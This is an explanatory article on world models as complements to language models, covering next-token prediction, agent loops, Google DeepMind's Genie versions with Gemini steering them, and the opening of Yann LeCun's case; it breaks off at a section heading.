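# World models and physically grounded AI as complements to language models

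## World models, language models and the jagged frontier

A world model is an AI system that learns to predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's Genie, generates a scene that a person can move around in, producing each new view as they move. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns mainly to predict text. Language models have become very capable, and researchers disagree about what world models could add. Some want to build the two side by side, some want to replace language models with something else, and some think language models already contain a world model.

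Prominent scientists have started companies to build world models. Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in San Francisco, and Yann LeCun quit as Meta's chief AI scientist to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage. For a passage of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the product has three factors, and each further token would add one more:

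$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2)$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens people wrote get higher probabilities. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a story runs "she knocked the cup off the table and it" and the next word is "fell". A model that gave "fell" a probability of 0.6 gets a penalty of about 0.5, and one that gave it a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3.

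Although nothing in this arithmetic refers to cups or gravity, text contains a huge number of descriptions of events, actions and their results. Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model can learn a good deal about the world by predicting such text. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Most current language models also accept images, audio or video, so the name describes the main source of their training data rather than the only kind of input.

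### The agent loop

The other half of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning and control engineering, where the basic object is an agent that acts on its surroundings. An example is a robot arm next to a table, about to push a cup towards the table's edge, ten centimetres away.

- The state $s$ is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the cup is, how heavy and how full it is, how slippery the table is.
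- The observation $o$ is what the sensors pick up. A camera shows the cup's position but not whether an opaque cup has tea in it.
- The action $a$ is the push, with its direction and force.
- The transition $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ once the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It describes how the world itself behaves.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid h, g)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It depends on the goal $g$ and on the history $h$, the record of observations and actions so far.

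The agent acts, receives a new observation, adds it to the history and acts again. Designers look for the policy with the highest expected reward over many such rounds and, if they want a generalist, over many goals and tables. Because the agent's observations reveal only part of $s$, textbooks call this setup a partially observable Markov decision process. The history supplies some of what a single observation leaves out. For example, if the cup barely moved on the last push, it is probably full.

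In the strict sense, a world model is a learned stand-in for the transition. An agent can use it to predict the result of a push before pushing the cup, then feed that prediction back in to predict the next step, and so on. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) calls such an imagined sequence a "rollout" and uses "trajectory" only for a sequence that took place in the real environment.

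### Four things called a world model

In practice the name covers at least four kinds of thing.

One is the passive video predictor, which estimates the next frame from the frames before it, $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)$. Its great advantage is data: any video will do, because nobody has to record which actions produced it. The cost is that the model averages over whatever the people in the videos happened to do. Say that four pushes in five in the training videos are gentle, that a gentle push sends the cup over the edge 5% of the time, and that a hard push does so 90% of the time. If the frames so far give no clue to how hard the push will be, a perfectly trained passive predictor puts the chance of a fall at

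$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.22.$$

That number is a correct forecast of the next video, but it is wrong for either push, so it is little use to a robot choosing between them.

An action-conditioned simulator takes the action as an input, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, and so gives 5% for the gentle push and 90% for the hard one. Genie is one such simulator, since its scenes respond to what the user does. Oh connects this difference to a ladder of questions drawn up by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. The first level, association, covers what to expect on seeing the cup near the edge. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if the arm pushed hard, and planning depends on it. The third, the counterfactual, covers whether a cup that broke would still have broken if the push had been gentler. The passive predictor in the example can be used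 only for questions of association. Recordings with the actions attached are much scarcer than plain video, and Zhu describes ways to get by with few of them. A developer can train on passive video first and add the actions later, or train a separate inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next.

In a latent dynamics model, an encoder, usually a neural network, compresses the observation or the history into a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. The model predicts how these numbers will change, using $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, rather than predicting images. The latent state is a summary that the network has learned to make, and it need not match the state of the world, $s$, one to one.

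Finally, people use "world model" for knowledge that sits somewhere inside a language model or a policy, with no separate part that anyone could take out and run as a simulator. The mathematics shows why this is not just a loose way of talking. The probability that an agent takes a certain action and then sees a certain result splits into two factors:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

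The left factor is a policy and the right one is an action-conditioned world model. An episode can be written as a single string of tokens, with a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. A single network with one training objective, predicting the next token, then learns a policy when that token belongs to an action and a world model when it belongs to an observation. Zhu cautions that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long periods. Ordinary web text is also very different from a clean log of observations and actions.

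### The same cup in three models

The penalty used in training largely determines which facts about the cup a model has reason to keep.

| | Takes in | Predicts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | The words "the arm pushes the cup towards the edge and" | A probability for each possible next token | Low probability on the token that really came next |
| Pixel-generating model | The video frames so far, plus the push if it is action-conditioned | The next frame | Mismatch with the real next frame, across the whole picture |
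| Latent model | An encoding of the frames, plus the push | The encoding of the next frame | Distance from the real encoding, usually with something added to keep the encodings informative |

The text model is penalised for differences in wording. If it favours "fell" where the original has "toppled", it is penalised even though the event is the same. The same sentence can also describe two cups of different weights. Language models can still explain what happens to a falling cup. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of the English article *Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?*, opens with a glass knocked off a table. A chatbot will explain it with several hundred words on potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six says that the glass broke. The chatbot's answer is fine, but people dispute whether a system that learned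 from descriptions can also predict what a particular cup will do under a particular push.

The pixel-generating model has to place the cup along with everything else in the picture. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and if the cup fills 2% of the picture, 98% of those numbers describe the table, the wall and the light. Uncertainty also causes problems. Suppose a pixel will be 1 if the cup stays and 0 if it falls, with even odds. Under squared error, predicting 1 gives an average penalty of 0.5 and predicting 0.5 gives only 0.25, so the best single prediction is a half-transparent cup, which matches neither outcome. Modern video generators avoid this by learning a range of possible futures and sampling one, but they still have to draw every shard if the cup breaks. All that detail can also help with training. As Zhu points out, a robot arm's action may consist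 of only seven numbers, so each video frame provides far more to learn from than each recorded action.

A latent model can ignore the shards and keep "cup on floor, broken", but it can also ignore too much. If an encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers, the next encoding is perfectly predictable, and the prediction error drops to zero although the model has learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, some designers have the model reconstruct the image from $z$ as well, and others penalise encodings that are all alike, as in some versions of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that LeCun advocates. Even then, a low prediction error alone is little evidence that the latent state is good. Zhu's test for a good latent state is control sufficiency, which means that an agent that has only $z$ can do as well as an agent that has the full history. Whether a state passes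 depends on the task. For example, $z$ must include the cup's colour if a robot has to fetch the blue cup, but not if it only has to keep the cup on the table.

### An old idea and an overloaded word

The idea of a world model comes from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions, so that a person can try out alternatives before committing to one. The machine-learning version dates from 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module, called the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with networks that learned compact representations of an environment without labels, and showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulation those networks generated. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan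 and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term then spread. In 2022 LeCun made a world model the centre of a proposed architecture for autonomous machines. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a form of world simulation, which started an argument about whether such a system counts as a world model.

Actions were part of the idea from the start, in both Craik's and Schmidhuber's work, but many later uses of the term "world model" leave them out. Zidan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often still use the term narrowly, to mean a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Zhu's definition, by contrast, is broad enough to cover nearly every capable network. It accepts any learned representation that captures some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

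The people who build these systems also complain about the term "world model". Li calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today", as O'Brien reports, and LeCun calls it a buzzword. LeCun uses it in its older sense, for something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

In the article that 蒋 adapted, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. She worries that the field will use it to hide every gap between today's systems and human-level ones. She says that researchers haven't agreed on what a world model should model, and that nobody knows whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence people hope for.

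The argument suffers because people use "world model" in different senses. Two researchers can disagree about whether a language model has a world model and both be right, if one means that its internal workings reflect facts about the world and the other means that it has a simulator to run forward. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes heated conversations like this, in which it was unclear what the two sides were arguing about. People also use evidence for one meaning to support another. For example, a beautiful generated video shows that a network has learned what scenes look like, but not that a robot could plan with it.

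It is more useful to ask which questions a given model can be used to answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table holds only memorised answers. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. That requires a simulator that includes the forces. On the same scale, "cups near edges often fall" is closer to a map, while working out how hard this cup can be pushed requires a simulator.

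### The jagged frontier

The same AI system can do very hard things and fail at things that most people find easy, and this puzzle drives much of the current interest in world models. The uneven boundary is usually called the jagged frontier, a name that comes from an experiment on office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results. On another task, which the researchers had picked because it lay outside those abilities, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The tasks had looked about equally hard, so a user had no easy way to tell which ones the model could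 do.

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the uneven abilities of language models. His examples included models that could solve complex mathematics problems but wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Newer models fail in different ways, but people still use the term.

Moravec's paradox, an older observation, holds that machines find chess and other apparently intellectual work easier than the perception and movement that any toddler manages. Zidan and colleagues attribute language models' weakness in the physical world to this gap, and see world models as a way to close it. Their explanation fits the robot that misjudges the cup better than it fits Karpathy's decimals, since video of falling cups would not obviously help with comparing two numbers. The jagged pattern of results may therefore have several causes.

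Mitchell describes another possible cause of the jagged frontier, which is that networks learn shortcuts. One network that seemed to recognise malignant skin lesions had partly learned to look for rulers, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Shortcuts like this work well on familiar cases and fail on others, and a network can learn them from video as easily as from text.

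People who agree on all of this still differ over what language models need, and there are four main positions.

- Google DeepMind develops Genie beside Gemini, its language model, as a complement to it, and according to Quanta Magazine the company is betting that a world model will form by itself inside a network that trains on enough video, simulation and other data besides text.
- LeCun, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, regards large language models as a dead end, and he wants a new architecture that predicts abstract states of the world instead of words or pixels.
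- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network trained to predict it well enough already learns a compressed and usable model of what lies behind it.
- Others want the system to store the world explicitly, as a record of objects and places that it keeps up to date, since neither text predictors nor video predictors hold a clearly defined one, which helps explain the generated dog in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that runs behind a love seat and loses its collar.

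## Google DeepMind's case: Genie beside Gemini

The best-known advocate of building Genie as a complement to Gemini is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In his view, text contains a great deal about the world but leaves out things a system has to learn from video or acting.

### What text leaves out

Hassabis set out the argument in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast, in conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Language models had surprised him because language contains more about the world than he had expected. He still thinks a lot is missing: how things sit and move in space, how the physical world works mechanically, and what people learn through their bodies, such as the angle of a joint or a smell. People rarely write these things down, and some are hard to put into words. A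 world model, as he uses the term, captures cause and effect and intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects behave that lets a child predict that a cup will fall. He expects robots to need this, as well as any assistant that accompanies its user through the day in smart glasses.

In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who lead the Genie team, make the case for world models by comparing their training with that of language models. According to Fruchter, a language model learns a representation of language by predicting the next word, and a world model learns a representation of the world by predicting the next view. The comparison is attractive because next-word prediction looked like a narrow exercise but produced systems that can do mathematics. Fruchter is betting that predicting the next view will be just as productive.

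Genie covers only part of what Hassabis says is missing. Fruchter notes that an observation could in principle be a touch or a smell, but for now the team means sight. Genie 4 has since added sound. A video can show that a full cup is heavy, for example by how slowly a hand lifts it, but it doesn't record the force. So Genie's training addresses the gap in spatial and mechanical knowledge much better than the gap in bodily experience.

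Hassabis also attributes some failures of language models to causes other than the lack of a world model. When Fry asked him about systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make trivial mistakes, his explanations had little to do with physics. In January 2025, on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*, he had also named hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the missing abilities.

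| Weakness | Hassabis's explanation |
|---|---|
| Poor grasp of space, movement and mechanics | Text seldom describes them, so the system needs a world model |
| Miscounting the letters in a word | Tokens can hide the individual letters from the model |
| Simple errors in logic and weak chess | The model doesn't reliably use its thinking time to check its answer |
| No learning from experience after release | Training has stopped by then, so the system needs continual learning |
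| Weak long-range planning and memory | Separate gaps, although he also expects a world model to help with planning |

Current models may no longer fail on some of these examples, but the division is still useful. Only the first row is clearly a case for Genie, because a better simulation of falling cups wouldn't make a model check its algebra.

### Four jobs for a world model

The Genie team mentions training agents more often than any other use for its models. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts, and a robot that learned by trial and error in a real kitchen would break things and might hurt someone. Parker-Holder calls such real-world access dangerous and costly. Video games are a safe substitute, but people have to build each one, and an agent that masters one game has seen only that game's scenery and rules. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes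 the shortage of rich and varied environments as the traditional bottleneck in training general agents that act in a 3D world, and proposes a model that can generate new environments on demand. In *Genie 3*, a conference talk on the next version, Ball and Spencer call the result an unlimited curriculum and a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Google's *Project Genie* gives the history behind this hope. DeepMind became known for agents built for single environments such as chess and Go, but an AGI would have to handle the diversity of the real world.

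The Genie 2 team tested the idea with SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. An image generator drew a forest with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door, and Genie 2 turned the picture into a scene. The researchers then told SIMA to open the blue door. At each step, SIMA chose keyboard and mouse inputs and Genie 2 generated the next frames. No agent had trained in that forest, so the same method can also produce new test tasks.

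Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, repeated the exercise with a newer SIMA and longer tasks. They stress that Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its goal. A video model that knew the goal might simply generate a video in which the agent reached it. But reinforcement learning needs a reward and Genie returns only pictures, so some other system has to judge whether the blue door opened. They describe the trial as a check that Genie 3's worlds would suit future training, and do not report that the existing agent improved by practising in them. Google DeepMind has since taken the idea further with SIMA 2, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has done so with simulated traffic.

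An agent could also use a world model to plan. Hassabis proposed this in a May 2025 essay, *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, which described his aim of extending Gemini into a world model that could make plans and imagine new experiences by simulating parts of the world. The agent would try several actions in the model, compare the predicted results and carry out the best one. Genie 2 has the basic ability this requires, because it can generate different videos from the same starting frame in response to different key presses. Genie 3 also lets a user type in changes, such as a shift in the weather or a new character, so it can simulate more kinds of what-if scenarios.

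In the SIMA trials, Genie served as the agent's environment, not as a tool for planning. SIMA responded to the frames it received, and neither announcement describes it testing an action in Genie before choosing it. Speed is one practical obstacle to planning this way. A planner that compared ten possible actions by simulating five seconds of each would need 50 seconds of generated video per decision. A model that runs in real time would take 50 seconds to generate that video, or five seconds if ten copies ran in parallel.

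Hassabis gave Fry a third use, as a test of understanding. If a system can generate a realistic world, he argued, it must have captured much of how the world works. This is reasonable up to a point. A system that knew nothing about liquids could hardly generate convincing rivers in thousands of different landscapes. But a realistic picture is a weak test of whether the quantities are right. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, gives the example of a watermelon that bursts believably in one clip, which doesn't establish that mass, force and momentum would stay consistent over hundreds of variations. The newsletter suggests some better tests:

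- Put an object behind a wall, walk away, come back, and check where it is and whether it is still the same object.
- Repeat one collision under changed conditions.
- Have an agent pick something up, put it down and return to it after doing other things.

It also recommends that testers count failures over many runs, because a company chooses the clips in its launch video. Google's launch material for Genie 4 contains such examples but no comparison with measured trajectories.

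The most ambitious plan is to merge the two kinds of model. Hassabis's essay was about turning Gemini into a world model, so he evidently doesn't see the separation as permanent. A single network that predicts both words and scenes could, in principle, use what it learned from one for the other. It might connect the sentence "the glass was too close to the edge" with thousands of videos of glasses falling. Gemini Omni, a Gemini model that generates video, is now also used as a world model by Google's robotics engineers. Genie 4, however, is still a group of models that pass frames and text to one another.

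### How Genie 1 learned controls that nobody had recorded

The first Genie is the version to study because Google DeepMind published its design in detail, in *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024) by Jake Bruce and colleagues. They wanted a model that responds to a player's actions. The internet has an enormous supply of gameplay video, but almost none of it records which buttons the players pressed. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), Genie 1 learned the rules of interactive environments without action labels or a game engine.

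Bruce and colleagues began with 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games, about 244,000 hours in total. Many clips were poor, so the team rated 10,000 videos by hand and trained a classifier on the ratings to find the good ones. The team kept 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours, at ten frames per second and a low resolution of 160 by 90 pixels. This smaller set gave better results than the full one.

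The system that learned from these clips has three parts, with nearly 11 billion parameters between them.

The video tokenizer, with 200 million parameters, turns frames into tokens so that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can process them. A colour frame of this size contains 43,200 numbers. The tokenizer divides the frame into four-by-four-pixel patches and replaces each patch with one of 1,024 codes, which gives about 920 tokens per frame. It learns the codes by compressing and reconstructing video, with a penalty for any difference between the original and the reconstruction. Its encoder also takes in the earlier frames, so a token can carry some information about movement as well as appearance.

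The latent action model, with 300 million parameters, is the clever part. During training its encoder receives the frames so far, $x_1$ to $x_t$, and also the next frame, $x_{t+1}$. From these it has to choose one of just eight codes, $a_t$. A decoder then receives the earlier frames and the codes, but not the next frame, and has to reconstruct that frame:

$$a_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}) \in \{1, \dots, 8\}, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathrm{dec}(x_1, \dots, x_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

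This works because there are so few codes. One choice out of eight carries three bits, while a frame of 920 tokens, each with 1,024 possible values, takes 9,200 bits to specify. The encoder therefore can't pass the next frame through to the decoder, and has to use its three bits for whatever would help the decoder most. The decoder can already predict most of the next frame from the earlier ones, because ledges stay where they are and a falling character keeps falling, but it can't predict what the player just did. So the codes come to stand for actions such as moving right, moving left and jumping, even though the network was never given the players' button presses.

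In the earlier cup example, a latent action model might give gentle pushes one code and hard pushes another. A model trained with those codes could then learn how likely the cup is to fall after each kind of push, whereas the passive predictor learned only a single average from the same unlabelled videos.

However, the codes capture whatever change is hardest to predict, which may not be the agent's action. Bruce and colleagues chose videos of platform games, which suit the method because a person controls only one character on the screen, so the hardest change to predict is usually that character's action. On a busy street, dozens of people make their own decisions, and three bits can't describe them all.

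The third part is the dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion parameters and does the actual prediction. It takes the tokens of the past frames and the action codes, and estimates the tokens of the next frame:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

$z_t$ stands for all the tokens of frame $t$. This is the action-conditioned simulator of the previous section, with inferred actions in place of recorded ones. Training hides a random share of the frames' tokens, from half to all, and penalizes the model for giving the hidden ones low probability. To generate a frame, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over 25 passes, keeping its most confident predictions first. Producing one token per pass, as a language model normally does, would take 920 passes per frame.

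Once training is over, a person can play:

1. The player supplies a starting picture, which can be a photograph, a sketch or the output of an image generator.
2. The tokenizer turns it into tokens.
3. The player chooses a number from one to eight.
4. The dynamics model predicts the tokens of the next frame, given the picture and the chosen code.
5. The tokenizer's decoder turns those tokens into an image, the new frame joins the history, and the player chooses again.

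The latent action model's networks aren't used in this loop because they need the next frame to infer the action, and during play that frame doesn't exist yet. The player supplies the code instead. The eight buttons are unlabeled, so a new player has to press them to find out which one means jump. Bruce and colleagues found that each button kept much the same meaning from one scene to the next.

The Genie researchers also tested whether the inferred actions could teach an agent. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, they used the latent action model to label videos of expert play, then trained a policy to predict those labels. The policy still needed a small set of examples labelled with the real actions to translate its eight codes into key presses. With as few as 200 of these examples, it scored as well as a policy trained entirely on real actions. A separate model of 2.5 billion parameters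 learned consistent controls from videos of robot arms, again without the recorded commands. These results are the best support for the claim that inferred actions make internet video useful for training agents, because most of the learning can come from plentiful footage and the scarce labelled data is needed only for the final translation.

Genie 1 was very limited as a world to play in. It took only 16 frames into account, or 1.6 seconds of play at ten frames per second. It generated about one frame per second, so each second of play took roughly ten seconds to produce.

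### Genie 2, 3 and 4

Google DeepMind has published announcements and demonstrations of the later versions of Genie, but no parameter counts or inventory of the training data. The Genie 2 announcement gives the most technical detail. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a latent version, and a large transformer predicts the next latent frame from the earlier ones and the player's action. The predictor is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a frame appears.

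Genie 2 takes ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs in place of Genie 1's eight codes. Parker-Holder and colleagues do not explain how the training videos came to have such inputs attached, or whether a latent action model inferred them. They do name a technique that makes the controls more effective, classifier-free guidance. In its usual form the model makes one prediction with the action, $\epsilon_a$, and one without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$ greater than one:

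$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

In a simplified case, the model predicts that the character will move one pixel to the right when it isn't given the action, and three pixels when it is given the right arrow press. With a $w$ of 1.5, the predicted movement is four pixels, so the character responds more clearly to the key.

The published Genie 2 videos came from the full model, which did not run in real time. A distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the full one, could run in real time at lower quality. Genie 3 was the first in the series to offer real-time interaction as standard. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this is hard because the model must process a history that grows with every frame, several times a second, as new inputs arrive. They also say that the consistency of Genie 3's worlds emerged from training and was not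 explicitly built in. Older techniques for navigable scenes, such as Gaussian splatting, rely on an explicit 3D representation, whereas Genie 3 uses only the frames, the text description and the user's actions.

Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported the launch of Genie 4, Google's first real-time world model that also generates sound. A few trusted testers had access from late October 2026. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan got access on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*), and developers got it a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

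| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p | 720p |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only in a distilled version | 20–24 frames per second | 24 frames per second |
| Stated duration | None | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | Around a minute |
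| Memory | 16 frames | Some, length unpublished | About a minute | Length unpublished |
| Controls | Eight inferred actions | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation, plus typed events | Keyboard and mouse, plus live text |

Genie 2's resolution comes from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*, and the lower end of Genie 3's speed comes from Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*. Kárník's *To musíte vyzkoušet* (2026) and 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) both give 720p and 24 frames per second for Genie 4. A widescreen 720p picture has 921,600 pixels, 64 times as many as a Genie 1 frame. Because Genie 4 also runs at 24 frames per second instead of one, it generates about 1,500 times as many pixels per second as Genie 1 did less than three years earlier.

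The duration hasn't grown in the same way, and the published figures seem to contradict one another. Reports on Genie 3 mention one minute, three minutes and several minutes. All of them can be right, because they measure different things:

- Consistency is how long the generated world holds together before errors pile up. For Genie 3 this is several minutes.
- Visual memory is how far back the model can reach for something that has left the picture. For Genie 3 this is about a minute. A user who turns away from a house and looks back after 40 seconds should find the same house. After two minutes the model may have to invent one, and the new house can look perfectly good without matching the old one.
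- The session limit is how long Google lets a person play. When Genie 3 reached the public in January 2026, in an app with the name Project Genie, the limit was 60 seconds. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers* attributes it to the cost of computing and to the dedicated hardware that every session ties up. Google raised it to three minutes in November 2026, as overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reported.

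For Genie 2, the one-minute figure was closer to a ceiling. Engadget notes that in practice its scenes often went wrong much earlier.

Google DeepMind says *Genie 4* allows around a minute of continuous interaction, less than the few minutes it gave for Genie 3. The company hasn't explained the drop. The computing power needed for sound, greater realism and live editing is a plausible reason, but there may be others. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects in Genie 4 can drift as a simulation goes on. According to 凤凰网, the model generates each frame from a rolling window of earlier ones and builds no lasting 3D scene, so a user who ends a session can't return to the same world later.

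These limits matter for the training-ground argument because a minute is long enough to practise opening a door but probably too short to practise cleaning a kitchen. Price is another constraint. 凤凰网 gives the cost to developers as $17.50 per million tokens of video, or about $6.05 per minute. At that rate, a thousand hours of experience would cost about $363,000. Google's internal costs are presumably lower, but for now outside researchers would have to buy the "unlimited" curriculum by the minute and could run at most ten sessions at once.

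Genie also responds with a delay. 凤凰网 reports that the picture responds to a key press after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection, or roughly 5 to 12 frames, and to a typed change after one or two seconds. This is tolerable for a person exploring a landscape, but an agent learning to catch a falling cup would learn the wrong timing unless it ran close to the model or the researchers corrected for the delay.

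### Gemini inside Genie 4

Genie 3's agents could do little except move around, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter list as a limitation. A user could type in a storm or a new character, but the agent couldn't cause such changes through its own actions. In Genie 4, the keyboard still controls only movement and the camera, and users type everything else. A user can walk up to a cup on a table with the keys, but has to type that a hand pushes it. Written language has therefore become one of the main ways to act on the world in Genie 4, which leaves a large role for a language model.

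Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) present steering by Gemini models as one of the main advances in Genie 4. Genie 4 generates the frames and sound, while Gemini Omni, the video-generating member of the Gemini family, anchors the simulation in how things look and behave in the real world. Google DeepMind doesn't explain technically how Omni does this. The public descriptions would fit Omni supplying Genie's starting weights, its training examples or some signal during play.

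Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and faster model, directs events. Popular AI describes it as a guiding agent that takes in the frames as they arrive, plans the steps of an event and checks whether each has happened. Suppose a user types that a storm breaks and the fisherman rows for shore. Genie has a short stretch of recent frames to work from and no plan of the event. The guiding model can break the request into steps: the sky darkens, the man looks up, takes the oars and turns the boat. If the frames show that he hasn't taken the oars yet, it can prompt Genie for that step again before moving on. The plan is written as text, so it remains available when older frames drop out of Genie's window.

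In a robotics experiment, a simulated humanoid robot plays checkers with the help of a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon writes a detailed, multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. Checkers suits this arrangement because a video model can generate a smooth, believable move that is still illegal, while a language model can keep track of the rules and whose turn it is. Popular AI points out that the demonstration doesn't establish that a robot trained in such scenes would do equally well in reality.

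*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a related demonstration, without Genie, that shows in more detail how a language model can steer a video model. Argon directed a pair of robot hands, in a video generated by Gemini Omni, to arrange five scattered Scrabble tiles in a row spelling "ARGON". Argon wrote a short instruction with a time for each movement, Omni generated the next piece of video, and Argon inspected frames from it before writing the next instruction. The task took 33 steps.

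The instructions that Rao's team gave Argon show where the video model needs help. Argon had to request one simple movement in a single direction at a time, and keep idle hands from blocking the camera's view of the tiles. It also had to state which parts of the table became empty after a tile moved. A person would not need to be told this, so the instruction suggests that Omni sometimes left a copy of the tile behind or filled the space with something else, and that Argon's statement helped to prevent these errors.

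Each model improves the other, but in these examples most of the benefit goes to the world model. Hassabis, by contrast, argued that language models lack spatial and physical knowledge, which a world model could supply. In Genie 4 and the Scrabble task, the language model keeps track of what has happened and determines what should come next, while the video model generates how it looks. These examples are therefore weak evidence that Gemini needs Genie. To establish that, Google would have to show that Gemini plans better when it can run Genie first, or that it understands the physical world better after training on Genie's output. The Genie 4 announcements report no such comparison. They also don't show how much worse Genie 4 would be without the Gemini models that assist it, so the size of the benefit is unknown in either direction.

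Gemini has meanwhile improved at spatial problems on its own. Rao reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of questions about physical and spatial situations, by reasoning alone, ahead of every other leading model. This weakens any simple version of the claim that a model has to run a simulation to answer spatial questions. It doesn't refute Hassabis, since Argon takes in images as well as text, and Rao doesn't say which part of its training produced the gain.

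Another of Rao's examples supports rehearsal, but with a different kind of simulator. Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and drop a can inside. Argon first built a digital copy of the bin in MuJoCo and practised balancing on three legs there. Rehearsal helped the language model with this task, which depended on balance, but the simulator was not trained on video. MuJoCo is a conventional physics engine, for which programmers wrote the equations for forces and contacts by hand.

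## LeCun's case: predict abstract states and stop scaling language models

Yann LeCun agrees with Hassabis that text leaves out much of the physical world, but he thinks generating video is the wrong way to supply what is missing. He wants machines to predict an abstract description of what will happen, without words or pictures, and to choose their actions by comparing these predictions.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks, so people listen to his criticism of the field. Investors have also backed his views through AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In early June it had about a dozen people and no product. Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company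 Nabla, runs it day to day.

### Against text, and against pixels

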